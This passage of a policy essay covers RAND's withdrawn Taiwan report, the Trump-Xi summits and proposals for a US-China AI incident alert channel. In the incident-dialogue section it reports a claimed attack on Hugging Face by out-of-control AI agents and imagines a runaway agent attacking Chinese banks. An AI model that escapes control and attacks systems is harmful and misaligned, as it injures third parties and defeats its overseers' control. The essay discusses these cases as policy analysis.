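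Jie argues that Washington once deterred Beijing from using force and Taipei from seeking independence, but that since 2018 it has moved towards "single deterrence" aimed only at China. He suspects that the United States would prefer indefinite separation even if peaceful reunification were possible. Because this suspicion concerns the outcome, an American promise about process cannot remove it.

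Daniels and Jie both connect reunification to the Party's legitimacy and think American policy has hardened. They also find that the two governments want incompatible end states but share an interest in avoiding war. They disagree about who made matters worse. Daniels points to Beijing's diplomatic isolation of Taipei, its economic pressure and the collapse of Taiwanese trust in "One Country, Two Systems" after Hong Kong. Jie blames "external interference", mainly American, and successive governments of Taiwan's Democratic Progressive Party.

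It is less clear how patient Beijing will be. Daniels reports that Beijing's stated preference is peaceful reunification by 2049, whereas Jie emphasises the Chinese belief that "time and trend" favour reunification. The RAND team assumed that the timetable is flexible and not tied to a date. The team's strategy of persuading Beijing to keep waiting depends heavily on that assumption.

### What the RAND team recommended

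Mazarr and colleagues write that Daniels and Jie both offered specific proposals on Taiwan, but do not list each scholar's ideas separately. The numbered recommendations are the RAND team's own, drawing on both papers, the workshop, and a review of American and Chinese studies. The team aims to make war look dangerous and uncertain to Beijing while giving Chinese leaders enough political assurance to be comfortable with a gradual approach.

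The two sides could begin with assurances. Washington could state that it does not support Taiwan's independence, seek permanent separation or oppose peaceful unification. Beijing could reaffirm that it prefers peaceful means and would use force only in the extreme circumstances set out in its Anti-Secession Law. The American statements would at least address the outcome, which Daniels says is what Beijing cares about. But Jie's account suggests that Chinese leaders would disbelieve them because of continued arms sales.

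The team also wants senior officials to talk regularly and warn each other of military manoeuvres, arms sales and major policy announcements. Advance notice of arms sales is sensitive. Trump's discussion of them with Xi in May 2026 may have violated the Six Assurances, a set of non-binding American principles on Taiwan from 1982, according to PBS News' *Trump weighs Taiwan arms package after summit aimed at steadying U.S.-China ties*. Washington could tell Beijing about a decision without consulting it, but Taipei would have to trust that no consultation had taken place.

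The team also recommends a Track II process with direct links to both leaderships and to the commanders responsible for the Taiwan area. One series of talks would try to define vague terms such as "status quo" and "peaceful unification", and another would work on crisis communication. The same people could carry messages if official channels failed, as unofficial contacts did in 2020. To be useful, Chinese experts would need close ties to the leadership, but in a crisis they might wait for its permission, as officials do. The team recommends maintaining and strengthening existing military channels as well, though it acknowledges that Beijing tends to cut them off.

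The RAND team's boldest suggestion is that Washington use its influence over Taipei. Taiwan's president, Lai Ching-te, has called the island a "sovereign, independent nation" and China a "foreign hostile force". The team thinks American officials could make clear that their support for such statements has limits, while still arming Taiwan and keeping their legal commitments. This would partly restore the dual deterrence that Jie says Washington has abandoned, but it could also encourage Beijing to treat more of what Taiwanese leaders say as a provocation.

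### The withdrawal

RAND withdrew *Stabilizing the U.S.-China Rivalry* (2025) within a couple of days of publishing it, according to *The Many Blunders of Trump's China Policy*, an article in the Indian news site The Wire. The only explanation on RAND's page for the report is "withdrawn for further review". In late July 2026 the page still listed the report as withdrawn and showed no new version, although copies of the full text still circulate.

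According to its general notice, *Publication Withdrawn*, RAND withdraws publications in "exceedingly rare cases", either to uphold its research standards or for other reasons, so the reason for this withdrawal is unclear. Two peer reviewers, Ryan Hass and Matan Chorev, had commented on the report before publication, and RAND had promoted the report's recommendations in a newsletter.

Sympathetic readers welcomed the idea that both countries should accept each other's political legitimacy and give up on total victory. Critics thought the study underestimated the threat from China's growing military and economic power, according to *RAND Report Proposes New Framework to Stabilize US-China Ties* (2025), from the news aggregator Improve the News. This criticism is unfair to the report as a whole, because Mazarr and colleagues call some Chinese goals "inimical to U.S. interests" and pair nearly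 every assurance with deterrence. The criticism is stronger against the proposal to restrain Taipei, whose benefits depend on Beijing's good faith. RAND's notice does not connect the report's withdrawal to such objections.

RAND's China centre later joined the Brookings Institution for a series of workshops that led to *Cross-Strait Crossroads* (Hass, Blanchette and colleagues, 2026), a project separate from RAND's earlier work. Brookings (2026) reported that four of the project's five policy papers assumed that Beijing's calculations could be influenced. All four recommended making Chinese leaders doubt that force would work, but they differed on how much reassurance would help.

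### Taiwan at the Trump-Xi meetings

After Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025, Daniels, Cutler and Thomas wrote separate short commentaries on the meeting in *Asia ASAP*. Daniels thought it stabilising that the leaders had met, but said there had been too little preparation for the meeting to produce more than a "vibe check". She wanted both governments to keep control of their bureaucracies and follow at least a "no surprises" policy, which resembles the RAND team's call for advance notice. She also advised Beijing to lift its sanctions on Marco Rubio, who was both secretary of state and national security adviser, so that later rounds of talks could cover security.

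Taiwan did not come up when Trump and Xi met in Busan, and Daniels wrote that "no news is probably good news". She noted that economic officials had run the preparatory talks. She also suggested that Xi may have stayed silent because an unwelcome answer from Trump would have forced Xi to send a political signal by acting in the Taiwan Strait while China's military leadership was turning over. On this reading, avoiding a subject can be a form of crisis management. But she expected that Taipei might come to worry about why Xi had not raised the subject.

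The quiet ended about seven weeks later, when the State Department announced an arms package for Taiwan worth some $10 billion, angering China (Fortune, *State Department announces massive $10 billion arms sale to Taiwan, infuriating China*, 2025). When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, Xi warned him that their countries could clash over the island (Madhani, *Trump tells Xi it's an honor to be your friend*, 2026). Chinese statements covered the discussion of Taiwan, but the first American readout and the final fact sheet left it out, according to FPRI's *Losing the Ambiguity, Missing the Strategy* (2026).

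Daniels's colleague Lyle Morris analysed the exchange for the Asia Society Policy Institute (2026). Trump said that Xi asked him directly whether the United States would defend Taiwan, and that he declined to say. He also said he would decide on arms sales after speaking to "the person running Taiwan". Morris concluded that Trump had not changed American policy, which should reassure Taipei. But he expected the prospect of a call with Lai to upset Beijing, and the lack of clear support to feed doubts in Taiwan. The same remarks could therefore alarm both Beijing and Taipei, a kind of mismatch Daniels had attributed to ambiguity.

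Trump then called a pending arms package a "very good negotiating chip", according to Chatham House's *Trump's approach to Taiwan could jeopardize its future* (2026). The $14 billion package could not advance until he formally sent it to Congress. His remark gives Beijing a reason to press for delay and makes the timing of a sale matter more than the weapons in it. Taiwan was expected to be on the agenda again when Xi came to the White House in September, according to CSIS's *Trump-Xi 2026 Summits* (2026). Congress received no new notifications of arms sales to Taiwan in October, according to O'Connor and colleagues. This could reflect a concession to Xi or an ordinary delay.

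## Applying the lessons to AI and other new technologies

The United States and China did not hold their first official meeting on artificial intelligence until May 2024. Fifteen months earlier, Daniels had helped write a report on how such talks might work. *Finding Firmer Ground* (Hsu, Chong, Daniels and colleagues, 2023) examines AI, internet-connected devices, large data sets and semiconductors, and discusses diplomacy in a chapter called "Opportunities for Dialogue". The Carter Center, a non-profit founded by former president Jimmy Carter, published the report on 7 February 2023, three days after an American fighter shot down the Chinese balloon.

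The Carter Center's press notice, *Carter Center Report Examines the Dangers of Tech Development in U.S.-China Relations* (2023), lists five authors without assigning chapters to them. The chapter "Opportunities for Dialogue" is closest to Daniels's other work. It treats the S&ED as a model, focuses on which offices should talk to each other, and calls for regular meetings, as she did after her audit. But a co-author could have borrowed these ideas from the audit, so the argument is best credited to all five. The assessments of the official AI talks that followed come from others, chiefly Ryan Hass of the Brookings Institution.

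### A short agenda and a fixed schedule

Hsu and colleagues expected talks on technology to be difficult partly because the two governments negotiate differently. American officials change with each administration but usually have wide latitude to explore options. Chinese officials often stay in one field for years but can rarely suggest a new policy without explicit orders from above. The two sides also fear each other's technology for different reasons. Many Americans see Chinese products as extensions of the party-state, while Beijing sees American platforms as a strategic risk because Washington promotes personal freedom and electoral democracy.

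The report therefore recommends a small number of high-level dialogues on the role of AI in warfare, standards for connected devices, norms for collecting data, and the fair use of cyber tools. Officials would address only the broadest questions, such as general rules for cyber operations in peacetime, and the narrowest, such as how to settle a particular customs problem. Joint research on sensitive technologies was out of the question. So were talks on semiconductors, because the United States had just greatly tightened its export controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment sold to China.

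Hsu and colleagues thought such talks might do no more than reduce misperceptions, but that regular meetings could also reveal enough common interest for a formal agreement, such as one "requiring human confirmation of AI decision-making in warfare". Within four years, two American presidents had reached understandings of roughly this kind with Xi.

They also hoped that modest aims would make the talks less attractive as leverage. Their cautionary example was a working group on cybersecurity, which Beijing cut off after American prosecutors charged five Chinese military officers with cybertheft. Obama and Xi restored a high-level dialogue in 2015, but it met only once more after the Trump administration renamed it. The example does not support their point very well, because Beijing was reacting to the indictment and might have cut off a less ambitious group too.

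Their optimism about military dialogues now looks less justified. They were encouraged that these talks had survived after 2017, when Washington made great-power competition the guiding principle of its China strategy and other dialogues broke down. But Beijing had cancelled three sets of military talks six months before the report came out and did not restore all of them until September 2024.

The advice on whom to invite is more useful. The charter of one American government committee on AI requires members from ten agencies. In China, three bodies contribute to the rules on AI, and one, the Ministry of Science and Technology, has no counterpart in the American cabinet. Hsu and colleagues thought strong working-level relationships had made such mismatches manageable in the S&ED, and wanted a similar process for technology. They also wanted American officials to consult companies regularly,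 since the Chinese state already has formal ways of learning what its industry knows.

A fixed schedule of talks would force each government to settle its own policy before explaining it to the other. It would also take some pressure off each meeting, because officials who already had a date for the next one would not have to declare the talks a failure if a meeting went badly.

### From Geneva to Shenzhen

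At their November 2023 meeting in California, Biden and Xi agreed to hold talks on AI, and their officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024) reports that the Geneva meeting produced no concrete decisions, deliverables or joint statement. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) describes the results as modest. By the standards of *Finding Firmer Ground*, modest results were acceptable for a first round, and the larger failure was that the Biden administration never held a second.

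In the Brookings podcast *From Geneva* (2026), Hass, who handled China policy in Obama's White House, called the Geneva meeting "shambolic." He said the two sides had not done the diplomatic preparation and arrived with different expectations about the agenda and likely results. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026), MacCarthy and Schonander cite Geneva as a reason to send delegations that combine senior officials with real technical experts.

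In November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This does not stop either military from using AI to detect an attack or to advise the person making the decision, so *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance* overstates the commitment when it describes it as an agreement to limit the integration of AI into nuclear control systems. The statement also required little sacrifice from either side, which was the main doubt about many of the promises in Daniels's audit.

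AI returned to the agenda when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Just before the summit, Carnegie Endowment (2026) argued that American models had found security flaws experts had missed for decades, and that Chinese models would probably soon be able to do the same. A few days after the visit, China's foreign ministry said the two leaders had agreed to start government talks on AI, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two governments would use the talks to look for "best practices" to keep AI models away from non-state actors, Semafor reported.

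The expected September meeting took place and produced more than Geneva had. On 20 September, Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in Manhattan and proposed that the two governments alert each other to AI incidents (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). China's commerce ministry called this round the first AI dialogue held under the two countries' trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Xi made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, and he and Trump agreed to establish a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for AI incidents, with another round of talks in November (Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026).

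The two governments published almost identical sentences about the agreement but named the technology differently. The White House used "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for all AI, and said that the leaders had agreed on it, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The Chinese government's English version uses "AI" throughout, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). This disagreement is much smaller than the one over "status quo" in the Taiwan Strait, but it suggests that the negotiators will not easily agree on definitions.

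Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said he opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep the technology under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The next day, Bessent told CNBC that both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

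This is much broader in scope than the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons. But it is one American official's description of a conversation, and the words "major" and "involved" are vague. A commander could be "involved" by selecting each target personally or only by approving a list of targets chosen by software. Bessent also did not mention a separate session of the AI dialogue in his account of the summit, so it is unclear whether the round promised for November took place.

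The talks of 2026 have followed some of the advice in *Finding Firmer Ground*. Both leaders endorsed them, and the subjects are fairly narrow. But officials have arranged each step around a summit, so the talks do not yet have a regular schedule. It is also uncertain whether the right people are taking part. The Treasury and China's trade negotiators have led the process, although neither builds advanced models or commands the forces that might use them.

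### A proposed dialogue on AI incidents

Godek and Elmgren set out a more detailed plan in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. Their main model is the MMCA, under which the two militaries discuss safety at sea and in the air. Each government would appoint a representative to lead a coordinating group, much as senior officials led the S&ED. Subgroups would include technical officials, cybersecurity specialists and people from industry, and would cover both military and civilian uses of AI.

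The existing defence channels would deal with military AI in the physical world, so the new dialogue would not have to duplicate them. If an autonomous American drone struck a Chinese ship, for instance, the two sides could use the defence telephone link during the incident and the MMCA meetings afterwards. Godek and Elmgren would introduce the structure in phases.

Its members would regularly share information about AI risks, past incidents and each country's own rules. They would also agree on a procedure for notifying each other of new incidents, and consult afterwards about what went wrong. But their first task would be to write shared definitions, so the two governments would still have to agree on what counts as an incident.

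Agreeing on what counts as an AI "incident" will be hard. Bessent said in September that the two sides should agree on the main risks, including non-state actors and runaway AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision), according to 信報財經新聞's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*. He also mentioned a hacking attack by out-of-control agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open-source AI tools, and blamed OpenAI's management for it. If the channel had existed then and an "incident" meant harm to the other country, Washington might have had nothing to report. If it meant any serious loss of control over an advanced model, American officials would have had to tell their country's main rival about an embarrassing failure at a leading American company.

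The comparison with the MMCA is weakest on who can observe an incident. When a Chinese fighter flies too close to an American bomber, both crews see it, and their governments can argue about the same event. When an AI model escapes control, the company that runs it may be the only one that knows. Its own government may learn of the failure late, and the other government may never learn of it unless someone chooses to disclose it. A notification system would therefore depend on honest reporting by companies as well as officials, which is a good reason to include industry in the subgroups.

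An early warning could still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If a runaway agent on American servers began attacking Chinese banks, Beijing might reasonably suspect the US government. A message that identified the source and explained what the company was doing to stop the agent would give Chinese leaders another explanation to check before they retaliated, though it would not prove American innocence. Such warnings are probably the best reason to have the channel, and they would not require either government to reveal how its most advanced models work.

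Godek and Elmgren argue that Washington and Beijing can sustain a dialogue when meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides see some value in taking part. The MMCA shows the limits of this argument, because its meetings were regular and narrow but still lapsed for more than two years.

### Unanswered alerts and export controls

China's defence minister refused an American call on the defence telephone link after the balloon incident, and an AI hotline could fail in the same way. But an alert is easier to deliver than a conversation and, like a message on the text-only hotline Christian Ruhl proposed, can be useful even if nobody has permission to answer. The email link for satellite collisions that came out of the S&ED is therefore a better precedent than the defence line.

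But a satellite warning mostly concerns where two objects will be and when. The recipient of an AI alert would probably want to know which model was responsible, whether it was still running and how to block it. Those questions need quick answers from someone with technical knowledge and the authority to speak. As of 17 November, public statements did not cover who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

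There is little public evidence for another worry, that Beijing will make talks on AI safety depend on relief from export controls, though this would be typical issue linkage. Washington kept chip controls out of its September proposal, and Beijing accepted the dialogue and the channel within a week. The published agreement contains no such condition. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened the controls again, including on chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Xi still met Trump and, if Bessent is right, agreed with him on military AI.

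That restraint may not last. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expected the new restrictions to test the improvement in relations. According to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026), the AI talks also grew out of the same consultations as tariffs and the trade truce, which runs only until 10 January 2027. This arrangement gives the AI talks access to senior officials but makes them easy to suspend if the trade talks collapse.

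MacCarthy and Schonander want the two governments to exchange technical practices without negotiating a deal, and to keep export controls, open-source policy and access to American models out of the discussion. Hsu and colleagues also saw little use in official talks on semiconductors. But they urged both governments to limit hostile measures such as wider export controls, advice Washington has not followed. Keeping chips off the agenda protects the dialogue only if Beijing is willing to treat chips as a separate issue.

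Unofficial talks can cover topics that the governments leave out of their own. In October 2025, American and Chinese experts and former officials met in Beijing for a Track II dialogue on the digital economy. They discussed semiconductors together with AI and considered proposals for more communication between the governments, according to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *Consensus Agreement* (2025).

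### Mutual interest without trust

Another Track II dialogue, on AI and national security, is the longest-running evidence that such contacts can last. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy have convened it since October 2019, according to Brookings (2025). R. David Edelman, a participant and former American official, said in the podcast with Hass that the talks rest on mutual interest, not mutual trust. Both governments worry that terrorists or criminals could use AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons, and that AI could draw the two countries into a war neither intended. In his view, they have to talk despite their distrust because AI could destabilise the relationship and, with it, global security.

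Edelman values the talks as a place for experts to test ideas that governments can later adopt or disown. Officials rarely have time for a hundred hours of discussion on one problem. Hass added that progress had been "very jagged", with some meetings that seemed to achieve nothing and others that suddenly moved the discussion forward. His experience supports the argument in *Finding Firmer Ground* for scheduling the next meeting in advance, although he was not discussing that report.

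Seven years of meetings are reasonable evidence that experts from the two countries can keep talking through bad periods, but weaker evidence that official channels can stay open. Beijing gains little by cancelling a meeting that commits nobody to anything, whereas suspending a government dialogue sends a visible signal. In August 2022, Beijing cancelled meetings between the two militaries even though they also had a mutual interest in avoiding collisions. Edelman's argument makes it likely that some contact on AI will survive the next crisis, but doesn't show that the incident channel will.

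Some people in both countries see the common interest growing. A commentary from Tsinghua CISS notes that AI company leaders in both countries have begun to speak more openly about preparing for artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across most kinds of work). Governments may still draw different conclusions from the same fear. When Trump agreed to the alert system in September, he also said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to keep American leadership, according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).
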